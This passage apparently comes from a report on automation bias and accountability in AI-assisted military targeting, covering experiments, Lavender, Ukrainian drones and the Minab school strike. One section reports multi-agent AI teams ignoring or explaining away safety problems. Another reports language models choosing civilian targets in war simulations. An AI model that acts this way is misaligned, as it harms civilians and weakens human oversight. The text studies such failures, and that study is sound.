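People deferred far more in a test where they could not check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or civilian location. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it was. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

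The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. After a disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine displayed the advice in a text box, participants changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements.

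Most people who switched had been unsure. In the laboratory, their average confidence in their first answer was 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for people who kept their answer. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless. The result shows that uncertain people readily let a machine decide, even when they believe lives are at stake. Trained analysts with live video might not do the same, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures.

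*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came closer to a working headquarters. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in a command exercise with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million people and sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million, with three compromises in between.

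After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot influenced 49 per cent of the cadets it advised, and the human adviser influenced 48 per cent. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice. Some of the changes may have come from being asked again, because no group answered three times without advice.

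Few cadets wrote that they were just following the adviser. Most gave reasons, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to protect civilians, but these reasons shifted with the advice. When the robot recommended minimising deaths, 49 per cent of the cadets it advised justified their choice by the number of lives saved, compared with 22 per cent when it recommended the opposite. An officer's ability to explain a decision is therefore only partial evidence of deliberation, since the same officer might have explained the opposite decision just as sincerely if the software had recommended it.

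Machine advice can also affect decisions people later make without it. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. The participants were not soldiers, but the result suggests that turning off the software does not immediately provide an independent human check.

### What helps people check advice

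A popular remedy for overreliance is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. However, participants in their own simulations and in the aircraft test had already given an answer before seeing any advice. An initial answer is a better safeguard if the person can go back to the evidence afterward, as participants could in the easier aircraft rounds.

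More time may help too, though Horowitz and Kahn's experiment cannot isolate its effect. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the time available and how much of the aircraft was visible both varied in those rounds. More time would be of little use to an officer who had no other information to examine.

Explanations of a machine's advice have had mixed results. A review summarised in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a list of three reasons for identifying a vehicle as a tank may persuade an officer without giving them any way to test those reasons, while a second camera view would at least let them look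 at the vehicle themselves.

In the drone simulations, the robot introduced itself as fallible, but this general warning had little effect. Information about testing had more effect on the West Point cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians barely responded to this difference. The descriptions did not indicate whether a particular answer was right, so the result shows that cadets noticed the information, not that it improved their accuracy. Neither experiment tested a confidence score for each target, such as the 0.94 on the Australian officer's screen.

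A more accurate machine can make its users less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and officers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. An update reduces the mistakes to 40, but officers now trust the software more and catch only 40 per cent, so 24 get through. A force that updates its software would also need to measure its officers' performance again.

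*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) recommends that officers write down their reasoning, that colleagues challenge it, and that headquarters practise working without AI. These practices could plausibly encourage checking, but the article argues for them without testing them. It also cites a finding that people accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when they are demonstrably wrong. The drone simulations produced rates in or near that range, but the West Point test produced a much lower one, so no single figure describes how people treat machine advice.

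### Whether people feel they caused the harm

People may check more carefully when they feel the result is their own doing. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the "sense of agency". They often measure it indirectly, by having someone press a button, hear a tone a fraction of a second later and estimate the delay. People judge the delay shorter when they press the button voluntarily than when something else, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain, makes their finger move. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

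*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) used this method with 36 women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could earn five cents by giving the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other the commander chose and gave the order. Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders' estimates were almost identical whether they gave the order (477) or only watched (475). On this measure, obeying reduced the agents' sense of agency, but giving orders did not increase the commanders'.

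The commanders nevertheless said they felt responsible. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on a similar question with 48 people, in which either a person or a robot carried out the order.

| Experiment | What the participant did | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Chose freely and pressed the button | 89% |
| 2018 | Ordered another person to press it | 81.5% |
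| 2018 | Pressed it on someone else's order | 41% |
| 2022 | Ordered a robot to press it | 86% |
| 2022 | Ordered another person to press it | 76% |
| 2022 | Passed on the experimenter's order to another person | 56% |

Participants felt more responsible when they commanded a robot than when they commanded a person, and their brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain. This is probably because they could share the blame with a person but not with a simple machine. They ordered roughly 22 or 23 of a possible 60 shocks in both conditions. The time estimates did not differ between conditions, but only 28 of the 48 participants gave usable estimates.

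These results are encouraging for remotely controlled weapons, but less so for autonomous ones. The robot was a mechanical device that only pressed the button the participant had chosen. If it had selected a victim or recommended a shock, participants might have shifted some of the blame to it, as they seem to have done with a human subordinate. An officer who approves a target from a list has a role between the commander, who makes the choice, and the intermediary, who passes it on. A force that expects officers to approve nearly everything pushes them towards the intermediary's role, in which people felt least responsible in the 2022 experiment.

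Rank and training may also matter. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared Belgian cadets, privates and civilian students who either chose to give shocks or obeyed orders to do so. Civilians and senior officer cadets showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely, while junior cadets and privates showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that officer training may restore a sense of agency that military hierarchy weakens. The study did not follow the same cadets over time, so the senior cadets might have had a stronger sense of agency to begin with. However, junior cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which makes that explanation less likely.

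Officers must also be able to refuse. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians that they were free to ignore an experimenter's orders to give shocks. Compared with the civilians, the cadets disobeyed less often and showed a weaker sense of agency when they refused in order to spare the victim. Civilians kept the money they earned from each shock, but the cadets' earnings went to charity, which may have made the shocks easier for them to justify. The finding still matters for a headquarters where rejecting the software's target feels like disobeying a superior. A commander who wants staff to question recommendations will probably have to tell them so explicitly and accept the delays.

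None of this determines legal responsibility, and a commander who felt detached can still be guilty. The timing measure also differs from a considered judgement about responsibility, since *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* treats the implicit and explicit parts of the experience as separate components. A difference of 50 milliseconds between group averages cannot show whether a particular officer deliberated. People's own reports of their responsibility may be more useful. In the 2022 experiment, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, although this correlation does not prove that the feeling restrained them.

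### What future officers say about AI

The West Point cadets were enthusiastic about AI but doubted its accuracy. The researchers scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored higher than civilians both on seeing many beneficial uses for AI (88 against 73) and on considering it dangerous (36 against 16). Civilians leaned towards the view that AI is more accurate than people (27), while cadets leaned slightly against it (minus 7).

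*What is Human in Judgment?* also summarises surveys of the US military by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow. Respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". That attitude seems compatible with close human supervision.

An officer might trust a system but refuse to take responsibility for its use because someone else chose its settings. None of the seven statements put to the West Point cadets covered whether they would accept blame for a strike that software had recommended. It would be more useful to describe a system with a known error rate to officers and ask whether they would sign for its use, what they would want to know first, and whether they should lose their command if it killed civilians.

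### When AI agents divide the work

Software increasingly consists of several AI agents, programs that work with some independence and pass tasks to one another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such teams on 12 tasks in two practical settings. The teams behaved less ethically than single agents, even though developers had trained the individual models to follow ethical rules.

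Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that much of the gap came from what they call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Having the agents criticise each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help, but making one agent the safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a written safety specification. More capable models did not consistently behave better in teams. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

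The pattern resembles Filler's warning about people who each handle a small part of an attack and feel like technicians, although the tasks were not military and a program has no legal responsibility to diffuse. Suppose one agent finds vehicles, another identifies them, a third estimates civilian harm and a fourth ranks the targets. If the second agent relies on an old photograph, the others may each process its result without checking the date. An agent serving as safety lead could be assigned to look for such problems. It could not answer for the strike, so the force would also have to name an officer who receives its warnings and can stop the process.

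### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how large language models choose targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted for the countries involved. All three models chose some civilian targets, in breach of the principle of distinction, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90, so a force's choice of model could greatly change the proposals its officers had to review.

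The models also accepted more harm as a crisis continued. Drinkall gave each type of strike a score for expected civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A reviewer would find this increase hard to notice if each proposal were only slightly worse than the one before. Comparing each proposal with a limit set before the operation would be safer than comparing it with the last strike approved.

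These results are dated, because developers have since released much more capable models. Drinkall also tested general-purpose versions that nobody had adapted for military planning, and he does not claim to predict how adapted systems would behave. A force should repeat the test on the exact model and instructions it plans to use, and again after each update. The simulations tested which targets a model chose but not how well it identified them in images, so even a model that never proposed a civilian target could still misidentify one from a poor image.

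### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages from these experiments are unlikely to hold in war. In the aircraft test and the drone simulations, a large share of the advice was wrong. An operational system might be right 95 or 99 times out of 100, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such reliability would make people less watchful. Participants also formed their own judgement before the advice arrived, while military users usually see the machine's answer first. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate automation bias. But professional skill, better evidence and the knowledge that the deaths would be real could all reduce it.

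None of the advice experiments tested whether people notice a target or a danger that the machine misses. An operator watching an automated defence for six uneventful hours has a very different task from a student answering ten questions. The experiments also did not reproduce orders to trust the system, like those the Patriot crews had been taught in training before they shot down the Tornado. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that such procedures could cause overreliance even if individual officers had no bias.

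People's stated views about AI are a poor guide to how they will use it. In the West Point analysis, these views did not significantly predict whether someone followed wrong advice. Several cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot changed as large a share of minds as the human adviser did. A commander therefore shouldn't rely on staff officers' assurances that they always question the software.

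The finding that probably applies best to combat is that people who are unsure and cannot check the evidence tend to follow the advice they are given. Combat often puts people in that position, and if reports of very short approval times in Gaza are correct, the seven seconds allowed in the aircraft test are plausible. Armed forces could learn more by planting a few known errors among the recommendations in a long exercise, with serving officers and the actual software. They would need to record how many errors the officers caught, what they looked at before approving each target, and how many sound recommendations they rejected. An officer who catches the planted errors by opening the original video has shown some deliberation.

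## What the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show

In laboratory experiments, people who were unsure and could not check a machine's advice tended to follow it. Recent wars provide much less evidence about whether officers do the same than air defence accidents do, because no armed force has published its records. Most of the evidence from these wars comes from weapons makers, governments defending their own conduct, and journalists quoting unnamed officials and soldiers.

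### How Lavender scored people in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli decision-support system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

Intelligence staff had trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for people with similar characteristics, using indirect clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. According to the officers, the software sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

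The number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold, and it peaked at about 37,000. Lowering the threshold could add thousands of weaker cases at once, so whoever set it had far more influence over who was at risk than an officer who later approved a single name.

The officers said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army let staff act on its output without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, who described himself as merely "a stamp of approval", recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, usually just to confirm that it was a man.

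At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10 per cent were wrong, about 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. Checking their sex would have removed any women, but not a male police officer or a militant's brother. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not an estimate of deaths.

Lavender's errors were only part of the danger to civilians. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. With a 10 per cent error rate, ten strikes on junior targets would hit about one misidentified man. The limits would have allowed 150 to 200 civilian deaths in those strikes. People set those limits, and more accurate software would not have changed them.

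The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

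The army's reply does not show how long analysts spent on each target, because staff under pressure can skip independent checks that an army requires. But all six accounts reached the public through one journalist, and outsiders cannot check them against the army's computer logs. If those logs record when each analyst opened and approved a file, the army could test the 20-second claim without revealing intelligence sources.

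If the officers are right, approving a name in 20 seconds was hardly a deliberate action, because the approver learned almost nothing about the person. But whoever decided to rely on the sample acted deliberately, knowing that about one name in ten was wrong and choosing to remove the check that might have caught those errors. That person bears more responsibility than the analyst who followed the new procedure.

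### Drones without an operator in Ukraine

With Lavender, a person still formally made the final decision. But in the drone swarm attack near Bakhmut in about 2024, AI identified the targets after launch, according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the swarm's victims were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones.

The public accounts do not identify who chose the area or who launched the drones. Kokhanovskyy's remark that everything in the selected area would be dead suggests a very broad target type, perhaps any person or vehicle the software could recognise. News reports described the attack as a one-time test. A Ukrainian commander presumably allowed it, but it is unclear whether soldiers or the manufacturer's staff set the limits.

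The main evidence comes from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and has a commercial reason to present them as lethal and independent. His account is still useful because he was describing a practice that many governments and campaigners condemn. But it does not establish how large the area was, how long the drones could search it, or what anyone had done to find out who was there.

There is more physical evidence for the Russian drone attack on a petrol station's propane tanks, which killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. A forensic analysis found that the drone, which resembled a small model aeroplane, had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

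Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to prove that anyone intended these deaths. But the operators had also chosen the petrol station, and if it served only civilians, the attack was probably unlawful whatever the software did.

If the station was a military objective, perhaps because it supplied army vehicles, the next question is what the operators expected to happen to people nearby. The crash seems to have been a navigation failure. The software did not select the sheltering civilians as a target. The case is therefore weak evidence that machines are selecting people to attack, but good evidence that removing the operator also removes the last chance to steer away or call off the attack.

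Investigators could identify the drone's chip from the wreckage, but not who had entered the target, what that person knew about the station, or which officer had approved the launch. A one-way drone may also destroy any images it recorded. If jamming cuts the link as well, Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, nobody can verify what the drone detected, even after the attack. The only remaining evidence of a decision may be the mission order, which in this case Russia holds.

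These two attacks do not show how often either side uses drones in this way. One interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets in Ukraine because of camouflage. According to the newspaper, Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone company, and the others it interviewed considered the risk to civilians too high. If that view is typical, poor performance may be limiting autonomous attacks as much as law or policy is.

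### Maven and the pace of the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is a decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources. The US company Palantir built it, and the version used in the campaign ran Anthropic's Claude, as *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains.

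Accounts differ on how much the language model contributed. Summers writes that Maven, with Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that models such as Claude help identify points of interest but do not directly create military targets. The difference may be partly in wording, since both descriptions are accurate if software draws attention to a building and an analyst then completes the paperwork.

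Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent US or Israeli campaigns did in theirs, including the one in Gaza, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). But the number of strikes does not show how long each decision took. Officers may have reviewed many of the targets months earlier, and a strike on a fixed building can follow weeks of planning.

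Older Pentagon data give some reason for caution about Maven. Air Force Times cites figures, first published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure how well an earlier version recognised objects in images, not how well the 2026 system ranked targets or whether it could tell when a building had changed its use.

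### How the Minab school became a target

On the first morning of the war in Iran, the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars estimates that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people and has identified 123 of them as children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The newspaper's sources were officials and others familiar with the preliminary finding, which the Pentagon had not published.

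The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A painted sports field and blue and pink walls made it look like a school, and by February 2026 anyone with access to commercial satellite images could have seen that it was in civilian use. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to US commanders, still listed it as part of the base.

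A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike. The discovery did not reach the people who developed targets. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly created coordinates from the DIA's data without checking current imagery. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that officials thought the building was an arms depot. One source added that there had at first been "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

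Senior commanders may have had a more direct warning. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that they had received database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. They approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

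A commander who is warned that target data is old knows what to check, even if the warning doesn't identify a particular building as a school. Suppose a force has 1,000 fixed targets with old entries, and comparing each with a recent image takes 15 minutes. The whole job would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 32 analysts. These figures are invented and leave out difficult cases that need longer study, but even several times as much work would be feasible for a force that can choose when to start a war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

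The Pentagon had also removed people whose job included finding errors of this kind. Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Bryant also said people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not create the error.

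### Whether AI contributed to the strike

People quickly suspected AI because reports of Maven's role in the war appeared within days of the strike. Samaa TV reported that investigators had reviewed Maven's role and that, in early accounts, officials familiar with their work thought human error a more likely cause than new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans.

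However, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). This short, second-hand description does not show that Maven selected the school, or that the strike would not have happened without Maven.

The March and October accounts could both be right. People failed to correct the DIA's entry, and AI played no part in that failure. Maven might then have presented the building as a priority target, and officers might have assumed that a target in the system had already passed the necessary checks. Or "overreliance" might mean that commanders used software instead of analysts who would have looked at recent images. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by finding out when the building first entered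 the target list and what Maven added to its file.

Blaming AI too quickly could also protect the people responsible. An officer who ignored a warning about old data made a human decision, even if software had ranked the target. But the software's design can also be at fault, even when the strike is called human error, if it hid the age of the data or made a doubtful target look thoroughly checked.

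The same technology might have prevented the attack. A program that compared old database entries with new images could have detected the sports field and the public entrances, then flagged the site for an analyst to check again. Summers argues that governments should use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. If a system ranks targets faster but does not make outdated ones easier to find, officers have more mistakes to catch.

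### The September hearing and the revised targeting doctrine

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike partly supports that concern, because commanders approved the target without correcting the outdated information behind it. But they may have hurried because of a deadline for starting the war, and no published evidence shows that Maven's speed caused them to skip checking that information.

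As in the air defence accidents, requiring one more signature would have done little without separate information. The signing officer would have needed to know the date of the latest image and have the authority to hold back the target until someone had looked at a new one.

Meanwhile, in April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The doctrine is not public. The Chinese-language article *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) summarizes it more fully, but its publisher, Sputnik, is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless.

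According to Sputnik's summary, current rules still require people to initiate actions. The doctrine also considers moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. The speed of future wars and rivals' progress with AI might eventually require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, said the revision followed years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations.

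If the summary is accurate, the doctrine does not remove people from targeting today, but it suggests that planners are considering having people supervise actions rather than approve them. Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets, so the main American rules on how officers should use a system like Maven may be in a document that the public cannot read.

The Pentagon approved the doctrine the same month Central Command received the findings on Minab. Nobody has said publicly whether the doctrine's drafters saw the findings.

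### Who decided, what they knew and how long they took

In each of these cases, an investigator with full access could probably identify a person who made an important decision. Without it, outsiders can identify only an organisation or a unit, and usually have to rely on claims about what its members knew.

| Case | Who decided | What they reportedly knew | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Unnamed commanders accepted the error rate, and unnamed officers approved each target | About one name in ten was wrong | About 20 seconds for each name, by one officer's account |
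| Bakhmut, Ukraine | Unnamed people chose the area and launched the swarm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine | Unnamed Russian operators chose the petrol station and launched the drone | The location and type of target, but perhaps not who was nearby | Unknown |
| Minab, Iran | Unnamed US commanders approved the target | Intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date | Unknown |

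Minab is the easiest case to investigate. The US military has the database entries, the warnings and the target file, and investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. They should be able to establish who approved the target, when, and what was on that person's screen. Dividing responsibility among many people is harder. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

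If the army kept Lavender's logs, it could match each approval to an officer. But investigators who examined only the 20-second approvals would find hundreds of similar mistakes by junior staff and might miss the single decision that made those mistakes likely.

The Ukrainian cases are harder. Nobody approved the individual targets near Bakhmut, so an investigator would have to judge the choice of area and the decision to launch. Ukraine has the remains of the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia attack, but because Russia holds the orders, nobody in Ukraine can establish which officer approved the attack without Russian cooperation, a captured document or a witness.

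The only estimate of decision time in any of the four cases comes from an anonymous officer. This is a serious gap, because nobody can show that AI makes people decide too fast without knowing how long they spend now. Even a correct figure would need context. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a target that a colleague had studied all morning, but it is far too little if no one else has examined the target, as the officers said was the case in Gaza.

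### What secrecy has concealed

The Pentagon's handling of the Minab investigation shows that a force can establish what happened without disclosing it. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reported that in early July Central Command had still not requested the third stage, a full review of the intelligence that the DIA normally conducts.

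One official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's other sources said both could have run at once, and that only a handful of officers had access to the interviews. If access was that limited, commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not learn from what had gone wrong in Minab.

The sources also described a motive. In 2025 a DIA review contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. One source said the Pentagon was now "in damage control". This is an allegation by unnamed people, but after Kruse lost his post, the agency would have reason to be cautious about volunteering another unwelcome report.

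The investigating general, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a report in April. Hegseth said in June that he would release it at the appropriate time. According to Crust News, his advisers later told staff to hold it until after the elections on 3 November, and it had apparently still not appeared by early December. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain its actions after it killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Some details of Minab may be properly secret, such as how the military collects intelligence, but the age of the image used for targeting is unlikely to be one of them.

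Trump has also publicly doubted his own military's preliminary finding. In June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame, but thought no report could be conclusive.

The most formal public finding is from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that US forces intentionally targeted the school. The quoted wording does not establish that, because an attack can be indiscriminate without anyone aiming at civilians. The mission also said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

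The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it was not simply repeating Iran's case. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, and the mission cannot punish anyone.

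No officer is publicly known to have been disciplined or tried over a target that Lavender recommended, either drone attack in Ukraine, or the Minab strike, though some may have been reprimanded privately. The Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg less than six weeks after a shooting that killed nobody, but more than nine months after the deaths in Minab, the Pentagon has not said who approved the target. Members of Congress have tried to force an answer. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, and Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth in September.

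## How commanders can keep control of uncrewed platforms

Investigators can find out who authorised an attack much more easily if the force decided who had that authority before the platform set out. A commander can limit where, when and what a platform may attack, choose what it does if it loses contact, name a successor and keep a record. Lawyers and officers have proposed detailed versions of all these measures, but the evidence that the measures work is mostly indirect. It comes from invented scenarios and from accidents in which a measure was missing.

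Real deployments have not yet filled that gap. The strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt deployed on 8 October 2026 with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said no carrier group had done this before. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that the Navy would not identify the model. It has not disclosed the payload either, although Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Another drone boat, the Corsair, had rescued a helicopter's two-person crew in the Strait of Hormuz that summer. These deployments suggest that the craft are useful, but they leave open the question in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

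### Understand, limit and investigate

One proposal starts from what commanders need in order to do their job. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control necessary for responsible command. Commanders do not pull every trigger, so Miller does not require a person to approve every engagement. Instead, designers must ensure that commanders can

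- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their troops
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller's example is a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than people do. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopter crews could cover the towns, where telling enemies from civilians is harder. To use the weapon nearer a town, the commander might also need to give it a list of places it must not fire on, or have a person supervise it. The example is persuasive because each limit addresses a weakness that testers have measured.

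A commander has a duty to investigate after a weapon's first error. Miller argues that a commander who keeps using a weapon without finding out what went wrong may be criminally liable for what it does next. If experts cannot explain the error, the commander may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

Software that mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier in March may mistake a tractor for a gun in April, for an unrelated reason. Miller's claim that an error can be truly unforeseeable only the first time is therefore too simple. Still, a commander who has seen several unrelated errors knows that the tests missed something, and can tighten the limits without knowing what the next error will be.

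### Limits that work without a radio link

A limit is useful only if the platform can detect when it has reached that limit. A time limit is the easiest to enforce, since a clock needs no outside signal. An area limit requires an accurate position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation. Suppose a drone boat then estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error that grows by up to one nautical mile an hour. After three hours without a signal, it should treat the boundary as three nautical miles closer than the chart shows. A limit on target types is the hardest to enforce because the software must identify the target correctly.

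The commander also has to decide what happens if the link fails. Miller would let a weapon continue only if the commander had already judged that it could lawfully operate without supervision. Otherwise, it should stop attacking. If a weapon cannot store such an instruction, the commander should plan as though nobody will be able to supervise it. Under a similar rule in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Miller cites, semi-autonomous weapons that lost communications could not select targets that an operator had not already chosen.

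An uncrewed boat needs somewhere to go after it stops attacking. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's top officer, warned in October that methods proven in Ukraine would be much harder to use across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A boat travelling at 10 knots would take about three weeks to cover that distance. "Return to base" is therefore a poor default for a boat far out in the Pacific, and its commander would need to choose a meeting point nearby.

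### If the controlling ship is lost

Vincent's account of Cao's announcement does not identify the officer who controls the Roosevelt group's vessel. In an invented example, the captain of destroyer A controls an armed drone boat, and at 06:00 the admiral in charge of the strike group approves this authorisation.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Commander | Captain of destroyer A |
| Successor | Captain of destroyer B, once that captain confirms acceptance |
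| Area | A square 20 nautical miles wide |
| Expiry | 12:00 |
| Automatic fire | Only at objects approaching faster than 300 metres per second and below 50 metres |
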